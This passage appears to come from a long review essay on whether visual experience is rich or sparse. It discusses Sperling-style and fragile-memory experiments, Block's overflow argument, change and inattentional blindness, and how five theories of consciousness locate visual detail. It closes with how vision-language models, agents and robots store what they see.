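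They estimated how many rectangles people had retained with the formula *K* = (*H* + *R* − 1) × *N*. *H* is the share of changes people detected, *R* is the share of unchanged trials on which they correctly said "no change", and *N* is the number of rectangles. Someone who guesses every time is right half the time on both kinds of trial, so *K* is zero. If someone saw 32 rectangles and was right on 75% of each kind of trial, they would have retained (0.75 + 0.75 − 1) × 32 = 16.

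With the latest cue, people retained about four rectangles, the usual limit of visual working memory. With a cue in the blank one second after the array vanished, they retained at least twice as many, and over ten more with the largest displays. Both cues came the same length of time after the first array, so the difference did not depend on how long people had to remember it. The cue in the blank also let them retain about twice as many letters, digits and zodiac signs, which are harder to group than rectangles.

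Sligte and colleagues think the extra information is in a third store, which they call fragile memory, between iconic and working memory. The benefit of an immediate cue came mostly from an after-image, and a flash of light removed much of that benefit. The flash did not affect the benefit of a cue one second later, but a new array of rectangles in the same places eliminated that benefit. Without such interference, some of the later cue's benefit remained for at least four seconds.

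This supports Simons and Rensink's suggestion that an altered picture may overwrite a detailed record of the original. But the participants in the main experiments had practiced for three hours beforehand, so they may have retained more than most people would. The separate store is also disputed. *The development of retro-cue benefits with extensive practice* (2021) reports that researchers widely attribute the benefit of a late cue to working memory itself. For example, a cue might protect an item already in working memory from the next display.

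### Block's overflow argument

The philosopher Ned Block uses these experiments to argue for overflow, the claim that people experience more at a moment than they can cognitively access. He distinguishes phenomenal consciousness, which is what it is like to have an experience, from access consciousness, which consists in cognitive access. Applied to Sperling's experiment, his argument runs as follows:

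1. People who glimpse the card say that they saw all the letters.
2. They can report most of any row if a tone picks it out in time, so their brains briefly hold specific information about most of the letters.
3. Working memory holds only about four letters, so people cannot access all of this information together.
4. The best explanation of their reports and their performance is that they experienced nearly all the letters, each with its own shape, and that the tone determined which ones reached working memory.
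5. So they experienced more than they could access.

In *Consciousness doesn't overflow cognition*, Brown (2014) says Block thinks that the overall balance of evidence favours separating experience from access. Block's argument is not meant as a proof, and Brown disagrees with him.

The conclusion depends partly on what counts as access. Observers could have reported any letter they still retained if the right tone had sounded, but not all of them. The experiment shows no overflow if information counts as accessible whenever a cue could bring it into working memory, but overflow remains possible if the information must already be there. *Grand Challenges in Consciousness Research Across Perception, Cognition, Self, and Emotion* (2021) reports a similar view from Morten Overgaard, who thinks overflow in the second sense is possible but very hard to demonstrate.

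Critics mostly reject the fourth step. Phillips (2015), in *No watershed for overflow*, accepts that the brain represents the identities of most of the letters, but he denies that we can infer from this which of those representations people experience.

### Letters without particular shapes

Someone looking at a distant shop sign may see that it has writing on it without seeing any particular letter. The philosopher James Stazicker suggests that people experience the rows they can't report similarly, as containing letters of no definite shape. They would then be right that they saw letters everywhere, but this would not mean that they had experienced each one as a particular letter, such as A or K.

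Sid Kouider and colleagues propose instead that people are aware of scattered fragments of the letters and aware that the shapes are letters of some kind. In an experiment they published in 2009, people mistook letter-like symbols for real letters when the symbols appeared among real ones. Ward takes this as evidence that people can feel they saw every letter without having seen them all accurately. But it does not show that their experience was indefinite, because they might have had a definite but mistaken experience of a real letter in place of the false one.

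Block finds indefinite experience hard to understand, asking how someone could be conscious of "a grid of instances of letterness" without being conscious of any shapes. Phillips replies that Block himself exposed the mistake behind this question in 1983, when he argued that even a picture need not be definite in every visible respect. Phillips also cites reading studies in which people did not notice that strings of Xs had replaced the words away from where they were looking. They may have experienced the surrounding text only as letter-like texture.

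This makes indefinite experience a reasonable possibility, but it does not show that Sperling's observers had it. They would have given the same reports if they had experienced twelve definite letters and then remembered that eight of them were letters but not which letters they were.

### Can a cue change what came before it?

Block assumes that the tone selects from what people have already experienced, but Phillips suggests that it may help determine what they experience. In his account, the brain first registers most of the letters unconsciously. The tone then directs attention to one row, and people experience only the letters in that row as particular letters. This requires only that the brain take a little time to settle what a person experiences, not that the tone affect the past.

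A 2013 experiment by Claire Sergent and colleagues gives this some support. The researchers drew people's attention to the place where a faint pattern had been, 100 to 400 milliseconds after it disappeared, and this improved people's reported experience of the pattern. The tones that worked best in Sperling's experiment came within the same period.

The cues that Sligte and colleagues gave a second after the display are harder to explain. If those cues changed how the rectangles had looked, the brain would have to leave an experience unsettled for over a second. For such cases, Phillips proposes instead that unconscious information about the first display affects how people see or respond to the second.

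Block objects that unconscious information is too weak to last that long. He cites an experiment in which an unseen pattern had only a small effect on later judgements. But that pattern appeared for about 17 milliseconds, and a mask followed immediately. The rectangles appeared for 250 milliseconds, a blank screen followed, and everyone knew the rectangles were there. Phillips reasonably concludes that unconscious traces of the rectangles could be much stronger.

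In 2012, Vandenbroucke and colleagues tried to show that information in fragile memory was conscious. They used Kanizsa figures, in which notched discs make people see the edges of a shape that isn't there. People detected changes to these figures more easily than changes to similar figures without the illusion, and the advantage was greatest when the cue came before the second display. The experimenters concluded that fragile memory contained the illusory shape and that such illusions require consciousness. Phillips accepts that fragile memory contained the shape but questions whether the illusion requires consciousness, because other studies suggest that the brain can complete such figures unconsciously.

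### A few things in detail and a summary of the rest

People can judge the average size of a group of circles, or the typical expression in a crowd of faces, without being able to describe each one. Psychologists call such information summary statistics. In *What is the bandwidth of perceptual experience?* (2016), Michael Cohen, Dennett and Nancy Kanwisher argue that a few items seen in detail, plus summary statistics for everything else, are enough to explain why a scene seems rich. On this view, someone looking at a tree might experience a few leaves in detail and the rest as green, leafy and densely packed. Their impression of a tree full of leaves would be correct, even though it did not include each leaf.

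Bronfman and colleagues (2014), in *We see more than we can report*, tested whether people get a summary of a scene, such as how varied its colours are, from experiencing each item in it. They briefly showed people 24 coloured letters in four rows, having told them in advance which row to memorise. People could also judge whether the colours in the other three rows were varied or similar, and doing so did not reduce the number of letters they remembered.

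A brain can estimate an average colour from a blurred image, but Bronfman and colleagues used a model to argue that it can judge how varied the colours are only by registering them individually. They concluded that people had briefly experienced the individual colours. Phillips accepts the model but not the conclusion, because the brain may register each colour unconsciously, and people may experience only that the colours are varied.

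It is also uncertain whether people can judge colour variety without doing worse at another task. Hirschhorn and Mudrik (2024), in *More than words*, cite a later study which found that making this judgement in peripheral vision impaired performance.

Ward and two colleagues added a hidden change to this task in 2016. On half the trials, they shuffled the colours of all 18 letters in the unattended rows while participants were viewing the display. In two experiments with 12 participants each, nobody noticed a change on any of 192 such trials. The participants could still judge how varied the colours were. This is what one would expect if they experienced only the overall mix of colours, which shuffling doesn't change.

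We would expect the same result if people experienced every colour but forgot each one before they could compare it with the next. Ward acknowledges this, but argues that such an experience would have no use. Even after nearly an hour on the task, it did not allow people to report a change to any letter, or even that something had changed. This is a good reason to prefer a simpler account, but an experience could exist without being useful.

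### Colour at the edge of view

In *The limits of color awareness during active, real-world vision*, Cohen, Botch and Robertson (2020) had people look around moving real-world scenes in a virtual-reality headset. The headset tracked their eyes, so the experimenters could keep the colour where people were looking and remove it from everything further out. Some people did not notice even when nearly all of the scene was black and white. People also missed large losses of colour when told to attend to the periphery.

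Failing to notice that the edges of a scene are grey is stronger evidence against rich experience than missing a change to one object. The colour was still missing while people looked around, so they did not need to remember how the scene had looked before to notice the grey. If they thought they were seeing colour all around them, they were wrong about the scene in front of them at that moment.

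Defenders of sparse experience can say that people never experienced much colour at the edges and just assumed it was there. Those who think people experience only a general summary can say that the coloured centre and familiar surroundings gave an overall impression of a colourful scene. Defenders of overflow would have to say that people experienced the grey but couldn't access it. This is possible, but if people can fail to notice grey edges, their impression that everything is colourful is poor evidence that they experience colour everywhere.

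The results do not show that people cannot see colour away from the centre, where Haun's model suggests a good deal of colour information is available. In the experiment by Bronfman and colleagues, people pressed a key when the rows they were not memorising had no colour, and Phillips reports that they caught 93% of these cases without any false alarms. The display was small and they knew that colour might be missing, which presumably made the task easier than monitoring the edges of a moving scene.

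The vision scientist Ruth Rosenholtz attributes many such failures to how the brain encodes peripheral vision. In her account, the brain summarises the image over patches that get larger with distance from the centre of gaze, keeping texture and general layout but losing the exact arrangement of details. This would let people recognise a street at a glance and still miss a small change in it. She adds that limits on how complex a task people can do at once make some searches hard even when the information is available.

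Her account explains how vision can be good for some purposes and bad for others without drawing a sharp line between attended and unattended objects. But poor peripheral encoding can't explain every missed change, since people in the blink experiment often missed changes they were looking almost straight at.

Peripheral summaries also don't settle how much a person experiences in a glance. The person might experience all the information in the summaries, which could be a great deal, or only a small part of it.

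### Missing something in plain view

In most studies of inattentional blindness, experimenters ask about an unexpected object after it has gone, so people who don't report it might have seen it and forgotten it. To rule this out, Ward and Scholl asked people in 2015 to report unexpected objects immediately. Participants counted how often white letters crossed the middle of a screen. After a dark red cross drifted past unexpectedly, the experimenters told them to press a key as soon as they saw anything else unusual. The red cross returned several times. Then a blue E moved across in the opposite direction for half of the participants, while the red cross appeared again for the rest. More people missed the new object than the familiar one.

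Ward concludes that these people failed to see the E, not that they saw it and forgot. The immediate report makes forgetting much less likely. But people can only press a key in response to an experience they can access, so a defender of overflow would expect someone who experienced the E without access not to press the key. Ward replies that experience would then have no point. She asks whether we should say that a driver who hits a child because his attention was elsewhere had seen the child in rich detail.

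People might also not press the key because they are unsure whether what they saw counts as unexpected. In *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, Nartker, Firestone and colleagues (2025) tested for this caution in five experiments with more than 25,000 people, asking each person about an unexpected object only once. In the first experiment, people judged which arm of a cross was longer while a red line appeared near the edge of the display for a fifth of a second. Of the 374 people analyzed, 107 said they had noticed nothing unusual. When these 107 were asked to guess which side the line had been on, 63.6% chose correctly, while chance would give 50%.

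A group could score 63.6% because about 27% of its members knew the answer and the rest guessed (2 × 63.6 − 100), or because most of them had weak information. In a larger experiment, even the 204 people who were highly confident that they had noticed nothing did better than chance.

In the last experiment, an orange or green shape moved across the screen for five seconds while people counted how often white squares bounced off the edges. Those who said they hadn't noticed it still did slightly better than chance at choosing its colour and shape, but not at choosing which side it had been on.

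To measure caution, Nartker and colleagues also questioned people who had been shown no extra object. In the last experiment, 71% of people who were shown one said they had noticed something, as did 7% of those who were not. In signal detection theory, these two rates separate how well people can tell the cases apart from how willing they are to say yes:

sensitivity *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

caution *c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

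*H* is the share of people who said yes when there was an object, and *F* is the share who said yes when there was none. The function *z* converts each share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, measured in standard deviations. Here *z*(*H*) is about 0.55 and *z*(*F*) about −1.45, so *d′* is about 2.0 and *c* is about 0.45. A positive *c* means that people lean towards no. With the same sensitivity but no leaning, about 84% would have said yes when there was an object and 16% when there was none. By this calculation, the leaning towards no accounts for nearly half of the 29% who denied noticing the object. But the calculation treats thousands of people as one observer, and the standard model may not fit them exactly.

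These results weaken the case for sparse experience, since people who say they noticed nothing may still have taken something in. They also weaken Ward's argument, because people may be just as cautious about pressing a key as about saying yes. Nartker and colleagues suggest that inattention reduces awareness without removing it, but they allow that the information people took in could be unconscious.

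The results do not support overflow, though. People used the information to answer a question, so they had at least some access to it. And weak information about a line's position or a shape's colour is much less than a rich experience of the whole display.

### Asking people how sure they are

If people consciously experience what is in iconic memory, we might expect them to know when their answers from it are correct. Comay, Solovey and Barttfeld (2025), in *Iconic versus working memory metacognition to evaluate the richness of perception*, tested this in a registered report, a study whose methods and analysis reviewers approve before the researchers collect the data. A ring of coloured letters appeared for a quarter of a second. One of the letters then appeared in the centre, either a quarter of a second or eight seconds after the ring had vanished. The 101 participants clicked where that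 letter had been and rated their confidence from one to four.

The computer added a letter to the next ring after each correct answer and removed one after each mistake, which kept accuracy at about 50% for both delays. As expected, people could handle more letters after the short delay, when iconic memory could still help. But their confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones better after the long delay. This difference was reliable but modest. In one of the further analyses, it was about 0.03 on a scale where 0.5 means that confidence does not predict accuracy at all and 1 means that it predicts accuracy perfectly.

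Comay and colleagues take this as evidence against rich experience, since people seemed to know less about the contents of iconic memory than about those of working memory. Some researchers attribute the impression of richness to inflation, a tendency to overrate the quality of what one sees. Inflation would predict higher confidence after the short delay, but the planned analysis found slightly lower confidence.

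Defenders of overflow have several replies, some of which Comay and colleagues mention. People had much longer to think about their answers after the long delay. After the short delay, their confidence predicted their accuracy better than chance, so they were conscious of at least some of what was in iconic memory. And if experience can exceed access, it can also exceed people's ability to judge their own answers. This last reply keeps the result from counting against overflow, but it also means that the opposite result would have been only weak support.

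### Letting people describe what they saw

Forced-choice tests might underestimate how much people experience, because people can report only what the experimenter asks about. A 2022 study, *What can we experience and report on a rapidly presented image?*, asked people for any five words about a photograph they had seen for 67 milliseconds. It scored each word by how much more often people used it for that photograph than for others. The scores were high, and the study concluded that people experience specific details even in a brief glance.

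A score of 1 would mean that a word perfectly distinguished its photograph from the rest. Hirschhorn and Mudrik reasoned that if the score measures how rich an experience is, it should fall when the picture contains less. They ran the experiment again with the original photographs, blurred versions and black-and-white versions, using about 200 people for each, and then repeated all three with new participants.

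| Average score | Original | Blurred | Black and white |
|---|---|---|---|
| First study | 0.959 | 0.957 | 0.964 |
| Second study | 0.964 | 0.950 | 0.967 |

Removing the colour never lowered the score, and blurring lowered it only in the second study. Yet other participants rated the richness of their experience, on a scale from 0 to 1, at an average of 0.50 for the original photographs and 0.25 for the blurred ones. The scores, unlike the ratings, are all so close to 1 that they may hide differences.

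Between 24% and 30% of the scored words did not describe anything in the picture. Many of these were general impressions such as "cute", but 4% to 7% of all the scored words named things that would have suited the scene but were not there. People may have recognised the kind of scene and guessed what it contained. A correct guess is scored as if the person had seen the object. Alternatively, people may have experienced the missing objects, in which case their experience was detailed but partly false. They were less confident about these words than about words for things that were there, which fits guessing somewhat better.

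The study shows that this score is a poor measure of richness. Five words could never describe everything in a rich experience, so the results do not show that experience is sparse.

Both sides of the dispute can usually explain the same report. If someone reports a detail, they had access to it, so it isn't an example of experience without access. If they can't report it, they may have experienced it without access or not experienced it at all. Phillips concludes that researchers have not found a way to settle the dispute without relying on how experience seems to the people who have it.

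Hirschhorn and Mudrik suggest that drawings might help, or reports combined with recordings from the brain and body. But people draw partly from memory and from what they know about objects. And before researchers can use brain activity as a sign of experience, they have to find out which patterns accompany experience, normally by asking people what they saw.

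## What follows for theories of consciousness that need detailed inner models

The failure to fuse successive glances is evidence against a lasting inner picture of the whole scene, and change blindness is weaker evidence against it. The main scientific theories of consciousness do not need such a picture. They try to explain what makes brain activity conscious at a given moment, and a detailed state that lasts a quarter of a second may be enough for that. But they still have to identify which activity gives an experience its content. If a single glance is as rich as it seems, that activity presumably contains a great deal of detail, and the theories differ on where that detail is.

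### Where five theories put the detail

Mudrik and colleagues (2025) compare five groups of theories. According to local recurrent processing theory, the detail is in the visual areas at the back of the brain. Signals from the eyes sweep forwards through these areas, and later areas send signals back to earlier ones. The theory holds that this local feedback is enough for experience, whether or not the rest of the brain uses the result. It requires sensory states that are rich but need only be brief.

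Integrated information theory also places visual experience mainly at the back of the brain. It identifies consciousness with a network's power to influence its own states, and what an experience is like depends on the structure of causes and effects within the network. A rich experience needs a rich structure, but it doesn't have to be a representation, since nothing has to use the structure to stand for the scene.

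In global workspace theory, many specialised processes run unconsciously side by side. *Consciousness in the Brain*, a review of current theories, explains that information becomes conscious when attention amplifies it enough to enter a network linking the prefrontal, parietal and cingulate cortices. The network broadcasts the information, making it available for speech, decisions and action. Visual areas may contain far more detail, but people experience only what the network broadcasts.

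Higher-order theories hold that a mental state becomes conscious when another state represents it. To see red consciously, a person needs something like a thought that they are seeing red. Kozuch (2024), in *An embarrassment of richnesses*, reports that almost all higher-order theorists think a person would experience red if their visual areas represented green but the higher-order state represented red. He calls this an "upper-deck" theory because the higher-order state supplies the content. In a "lower-deck" theory, the visual areas supply the content and the higher-order state only makes it conscious.

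Predictive processing theories, such as Seth's, require the brain to have expectations about detail, but not to represent all of it. For example, the brain's model might include the expectation that a curtain has more pattern on it without specifying the pattern.

The table gives the explanation that each theory most naturally suggests for the railing that moved in the flicker experiment. Nobody has confirmed these explanations by experiment.

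| Theory | Why a viewer misses the move | What would count against the theory |
|---|---|---|
| Local recurrent processing | The viewer experiences both positions but does not retain or compare them | Normal local feedback without any experience |
| Integrated information | The viewer experiences the railing each time but does not register the difference | An experience whose content has no matching structure in the network |
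| Global workspace | The railing's exact position does not reach the workspace | Clearly experienced content that is missing from the workspace |
| Higher-order | No higher state represents the railing as having moved | Experienced detail that no higher state represents (for upper-deck theories) |
| Predictive processing | The expectation of a railing fits both pictures well enough | An experience that does not follow the brain's best prediction |

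### One missed change, opposite readings

Supporters of recurrent processing and workspace theories can agree completely about what happens in the viewer's brain. *Perceptual and attentional impairments of conscious access involve distinct neural mechanisms* describes a scheme that both theories use, in which masking a picture interrupts local feedback in the visual areas. Drawing attention away from the picture interrupts the exchange between those areas and the frontal and parietal cortex, but leaves local feedback largely intact. So if the viewer simply isn't attending to the railing, local feedback about it should continue. Recurrent processing theory then implies that the viewer experiences the railing's position, while workspace theory implies that they don't, so the missed change can't show which theory is right.

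Kim and Chong (2026), in *Reappraising intuitions about consciousness*, trace the disagreement to what people expect consciousness to do. Theorists who think sensory representations are enough for experience say the failure comes after perception, when the viewer does not remember or compare the pictures, and they accept that people can have experiences they cannot use. Higher-order theorists accept that people can use information they do not experience. Their best-known example is blindsight, in which people with damage to the primary visual cortex can identify features of things they say they cannot see.

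Kim and Chong think both sides may have exaggerated the gap between experience and what people can do. A person might be aware of an object's colour but not its shape, or of its coarse outline but not its fine detail. People viewing displays like Sperling's letters and Landman's rectangles reported partial and generic experiences when experimenters offered them suitable answers. Similarly, someone might experience a railing at roughly waist height in both pictures, with no exact position to compare.

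This is a sensible alternative to treating the railing as either fully experienced or not experienced at all. It can't rule out a richer experience that has no effect on behaviour, because Kim and Chong deliberately consider only forms of consciousness that people can use and report.

Another argument is that a difference people can't detect may still affect their experience. *V1 as an egocentric cognitive map* describes a display that fills someone's view and gets brighter in steps too small to detect. If undetected steps never changed the experience, the display could become far brighter without ever looking different. This weakens one reason for thinking that experience requires feedback. Supporters of that idea had concluded that activity in V1, the earliest visual area, is not conscious on its own, because V1 responds to changes people can't detect. But a person might experience each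 level of brightness without being able to tell it from the last.

### Kozuch's argument from richness

Kozuch uses the apparent richness of experience to argue against upper-deck theories that place the content of experience in the prefrontal cortex, the front part of the frontal lobes. If these theories are right, everything a person experiences at a given moment must have a representation there with the same content. He calls this the Parity Thesis.

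People looking at a beach seem to experience colours and shapes in many places, fine detail at the centre of their view, and some colour or brightness everywhere. Kozuch therefore asks whether anything the prefrontal cortex does could involve so many representations. People can attend to only four or five separate locations at once, or about eight when the objects are far apart. Visual working memory can hold as many as 24 items in special displays, such as rows of same-coloured circles, but even that seems far too few for a beach.

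The prefrontal cortex also helps people judge how reliable their perceptions are. Experiments usually ask for only one or two such judgements at a time, so nobody knows how many the brain can make at once. But Kozuch doubts that the brain constantly assesses the brightness of every part of the view.

A larger memory would not necessarily help theories that require a detailed model in prefrontal cortex, because its contents might be stored outside that region. Leading theories of visual working memory place its contents in visual or parietal areas. The larger store called fragile memory also seems to depend on visual areas, and magnetic stimulation of a prefrontal area involved in working memory did not appear to affect fragile memory's capacity.

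Kozuch also argues that the brain would waste effort by copying detail into the prefrontal cortex when it could use the detail already in the visual areas. This resembles O'Regan's case for an outside memory, except that the memory is within the brain.

The evidence about capacity is good, but it counts against upper-deck theories only if experience is as rich as it seems. Kozuch treats widely shared descriptions of experience as evidence unless something outweighs them, and argues that change blindness does not outweigh them.

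### Does change blindness spare sensory content?

Kozuch distinguishes sensory content, such as colour, shape and motion, from perceptual content, such as what kind of thing an object is. Someone who misses the gorilla among the basketball players may still experience a black moving shape without seeing it as a gorilla. Someone who doesn't notice a jet engine vanishing from a photograph and reappearing may likewise experience its colours and shapes whenever it is there, but fail to represent the change.

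Rensink (2000), in *When Good Observers Go Bad*, had already suggested that people who miss a gorilla might see it without recognising it, which he called "inattentional agnosia". But for change blindness, he concluded that people in the flicker experiment who did not respond had not experienced a change, because they were waiting to respond as soon as they saw one. This conclusion is compatible with Kozuch's view, because Rensink distinguished seeing that something is there from seeing it change.

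Failure of recognition explains the gorilla well but explains many missed changes poorly. A viewer who misses the railing's move can recognise a railing in both pictures. People giving directions apparently recognised the experimenter as a student but did not notice when a different student took over. In both cases, people kept the category but either lost the detail or did not compare it. Kozuch can still say that representing a change requires more than sensory content, but then the experiments are only compatible with rich sensory content and do not show that people had it.

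In *The Bandwidth of Perceptual Awareness Is Constrained by Specific High-Level Visual Features* (2022), Michael Cohen and colleagues used artificial neural networks to predict which changes to a scene people would notice. The networks' later layers, which respond to more complex features, predicted this extremely well, while the earlier layers did not. This supports Kozuch's suggestion that the limit comes after basic sensory processing. But the limit could be on what people experience or only on what they notice and report.

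Kozuch says that people in the virtual reality experiment with grey edges may have experienced the grey without recognising that the colour had gone. He claims only that people experience colour *or brightness* across the whole field of view, so a grey edge is consistent with his claim. This makes the claim easier to defend, but it also means that the prefrontal cortex would have to represent less.

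### The defence of sparse experience

The obvious way to save an upper-deck theory is to deny that experience is so rich. If Cohen, Dennett and Kanwisher are right that people experience a few things in detail and only a summary of the rest, the prefrontal cortex has much less to represent.

Kozuch objects that an experience must have the same content as the brain state behind it. If that state summarizes a group of circles only by their average size, each circle should look average, but the circles look different from one another. But a summary can also include how much the sizes vary, so someone might experience circles of various sizes without experiencing a definite size for each.

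In The Brains Blog's *Symposium on Haun, Tononi, Koch, and Tsuchiya*, Andrew Haun and three colleagues, including Giulio Tononi, who developed integrated information theory, say that an array of coloured discs looks like definite discs. They find it inconceivable that someone could instead experience a few discs plus the probabilities of others. They also think experiments make experience seem poorer than it is because participants are asked about so little of it. In their view, someone who misses the gorilla in the basketball video still experiences the players, the background, the edges of the screen and their arrangement.

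In the same symposium, Cristian Giron, the higher-order theorist Hakwan Lau and J.D. Knotts take change blindness as evidence that people's impression of richness is unreliable. They point out that, at the edge of view, people are more inclined to report seeing something that isn't there, and suggest that this bias may help explain the impression. Haun and colleagues reply that the bias mainly affects things people can barely see. Phillips treats richness and overflow as separate questions, since an experience could be rich and still be accessible. That possibility would help workspace theorists only if the workspace can hold more than working memory experiments suggest.

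Defenders of sparse experience also have to assume that people form summaries of what they are not attending to. In an experiment in *Ensemble perception requires attention*, people did a demanding task at the centre of a display while the average tilt of the lines around it sometimes changed. When unexpectedly questioned, 61% correctly said whether they had seen anything besides the central target, and 52% correctly said whether the average tilt had changed. Neither figure was reliably better than guessing. The reported statistics imply only 23 participants, too few to rule out a modest ability to summarize unattended things. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that summaries fill in everything outside attention.

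### What the 2025 test found in the prefrontal cortex

Supporters of workspace and integrated information theories agreed with neutral researchers on a set of predictions before testing them on 256 people. Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, showed people faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. The team recorded brain activity with scanners, magnetic sensors outside the head, and electrodes inside the skulls of patients with epilepsy.

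They then trained computer programs to work out from the recordings what a person was looking at. The table shows roughly how often the programs were right. The electrode result for face orientation combines activity from several trials.

| Content and method | Guessing (%) | Back of the brain (%) | Prefrontal cortex (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face or object, electrodes | 50 | Over 95 | 70 |
| Face or object, scanner | 50 | 75 | 60 |
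| Direction a face was turned, electrodes | 33 | 95 | No better than guessing |
| Direction a face was turned, scanner | 33 | 45 | No better than guessing |

The programs could identify a face's direction from magnetic recordings of the prefrontal cortex, but only 35% of the time, and the signal may have spread from the back of the brain. The team found no prefrontal information about which particular face, object or letter people were seeing. Adding prefrontal recordings to those from the back of the brain did not improve the programs' accuracy.

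These results support Kozuch's conclusion without relying on his claim that experience is rich. People were attending to one large object in the centre of their view. Even a workspace that can hold only one item should have been able to hold the direction of a face. The results challenge upper-deck theories for the same reason, but not lower-deck theories, which leave such detail in the visual areas.

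A program may miss information that is present. The electrodes recorded the combined activity of many cells, and Ferrante and colleagues acknowledge that they did not record from single cells. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) sets out further tests in monkeys and mice. Workspace theorists could also keep the idea of broadcasting but change their account of which brain areas do it.

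Finding information in the prefrontal cortex doesn't show that the information is conscious. *Brain Representation in Conscious and Unconscious Vision* reports that frontal and parietal areas represent things people do not consciously see, and that these representations partly resemble those of things people do consciously see. It concludes that these areas probably do not produce conscious perception by broadcasting information.

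Workspace theorists had also predicted a second burst of prefrontal activity when the picture disappeared, since the person's experience clearly changed then. In the main analysis, none of the 655 prefrontal electrodes showed the expected bursts both when the picture appeared and when it disappeared. People presumably saw the picture vanish, but the predicted update in the workspace was missing, which is the opposite of the problem that change blindness raises.

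Supporters of integrated information theory predicted that early visual areas would stay synchronised with areas that respond to faces or objects for as long as people saw the picture, but the synchrony was brief. The electrodes may have missed longer synchrony, since only 12 were in the earliest visual areas. In an analysis of how long activity patterns lasted, information about a face's direction also faded from the back of the brain after half a second, even when the face stayed in view for longer.

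The detailed information found in the back of the brain also fits local recurrent processing theory. But visual areas would have to process the pictures whether or not this processing was enough for conscious experience. People consciously saw all the pictures, so the experiment could not separate the activity that makes a picture conscious from the activity that merely processes it.

### Space across the blind spot

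In *Integrated information and predictive processing theories of consciousness* (Corcoran, Haun and colleagues, 2025), supporters of rival theories jointly compare integrated information theory with two predictive theories, active inference and neurorepresentationalism. *Protocol for investigating the warping of spatial experience across the blind spot* (Abbatecola, 't Hart and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to test these theories against one another. The part of the visual cortex that corresponds to one eye's blind spot receives no direct signals from that eye and has different connections from its surroundings. If the structure of the network determines how space looks, as integrated information theory claims, two dots on either side of the blind spot might look closer together than equally spaced dots elsewhere.

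Both predictive theories predict that the brain's model will compensate for the blind spot. Active inference predicts that judgements across it will be as accurate on average as judgements elsewhere but more variable, because the brain has less information there. Neurorepresentationalism, which explains experience as a combination of inferences across features and senses, predicts little or no distortion. Abbatecola and colleagues plan to test 32 people in each of three experiments, on distance, size and the curvature of movement.

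Earlier studies found little or no distortion, but they were designed to test whether the brain joins the edges of the blind spot. The new experiments keep the dots away from the blind spot's edges to avoid filling-in. If people judge the distances correctly, that will count against the prediction from integrated information theory, but it will not show that the brain has a detailed inner model, because a model can get the distance between two dots right without containing any detail about what lies between them.

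### Must a brain state match the experience?

Kozuch's argument assumes that an experience and the brain state behind it have the same content. Someone who, like Noë, explains a scene's presence in experience by our access to it can challenge this assumption. Suppose a person looking at a lamp also experiences the patterned curtain beside it as detailed. If part of that experience is the ability to bring the pattern into view by looking, the brain has to be able to direct the eyes to the pattern, but it doesn't have to store the detail, and no brain state alone has to match the whole content of the experience. It would then be a mistake to look for such a state, whether in the prefrontal cortex or at the back of the brain.

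The reply is that the curtain may only cause the experience. It affects the person's eyes and has taught them what they would find by looking, but the experience might still consist entirely in the resulting brain state. Suppose someone removed the curtain's pattern without changing anything in the person's brain. If the pattern was part of the experience, the experience would change at once, although the person could not notice any difference. If it was only a cause, the experience would stay the same until the pattern's loss affected the brain. The second answer seems more natural, and dreams give some independent reason to accept it.

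A brain state can also match the experience without containing the whole pattern. If the person experiences only *that* the curtain has a detailed pattern, a general expectation of detail would match the experience. The access theorist's challenge is stronger if people experience the particular pattern while their brains represent only that there is one. To show this, researchers would need evidence about the experience and the brain state at the same moment.

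## Would an artificial system need inner representations to have visual experience?

Engineers can record every inner state of an artificial system, which nobody can do with a human brain. But nobody knows whether any such system has visual experience, so there is no known case to compare the recordings with. The remaining question is what a machine would need to have inside it if it did see a kitchen the way a person does.

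The idea of an outside memory gives only part of the answer. Suppose a robot stores almost nothing about a kitchen and turns its camera to the kettle whenever it needs to know whether the kettle is on. If this robot sees the kitchen, then seeing a kitchen does not require a detailed inner model. This is the weakest of the three claims against inner representation. But when the camera points at the kettle, the kettle's indicator light changes the robot's inner state, which affects what the robot does next. The robot's experience might consist in these brief states. The example therefore supports neither the stronger claim that experience is something other than activating representations nor the strongest claim, that these states have no content.

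### Three ways to build a system that looks

A vision-language model takes in pictures and text and produces text. Given a photograph of a kitchen, it typically divides the photograph into small patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers called a visual token. The tokens join the words of the user's question in the model's context, the material it works from. The model then produces its answer a piece at a time. At each step, a mechanism called attention, which is only loosely related to human attention, gives some tokens more weight than others. Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2026) point out in *An Exam for Active Observers* that the model encodes the image only once but may shift attention among the tokens as it reasons.

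In this design, the detail is stored inside the system for as long as the context lasts. This is closer to the old idea of a panoramic buffer than anything experimenters have found in people. Yet the later steps use the encoding somewhat as a person uses a kitchen they are looking at, drawing on the relevant part when a question comes up. Unlike the kitchen, the encoding never changes. If someone switches the kettle off, the tokens still represent a glowing light, and attention cannot recover a detail that the encoder missed.

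An agent is a model that can take actions, such as running code. When someone asks about the kettle, an agent might crop that part of the photograph, enlarge it and encode the result as new tokens. Until then, the fine detail is in the image file, or in the kitchen itself if the agent can take new photographs. Either way, the agent has to keep the question, a rough idea of where the kettle is and a record of what it has tried. It usually keeps its earlier crops in its context too, so its inner store grows as it looks, whereas each human fixation overwrites the detail of the last.

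A robot with a movable camera doesn't have to store the details of the kitchen, because it can point the camera at whatever it needs. To aim the camera, it has to keep track of where the camera is pointing and what turning it will do. It could learn this by trial and error. O'Regan and Noë imagine engineers steering an underwater vessel around the wreck of the Titanic after a monster has mixed up the cables. They could press each button, watch which lights and screens change, and gradually work out which controls move the vessel and which readings come from its cameras.

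| Design | Where the fine detail is | What the system has to keep | Can it discover that the kettle has gone off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model with one photograph | In the encoding | The encoding and the question | No |
| Agent that crops the photograph | In the image file | The question, a rough view and a record of its attempts | No |
| Agent that takes new photographs | In the kitchen | The same, and how to aim the camera | Yes |
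| Robot that steers its camera | In the kitchen | The task, the camera's direction and the effects of moving it | Yes |

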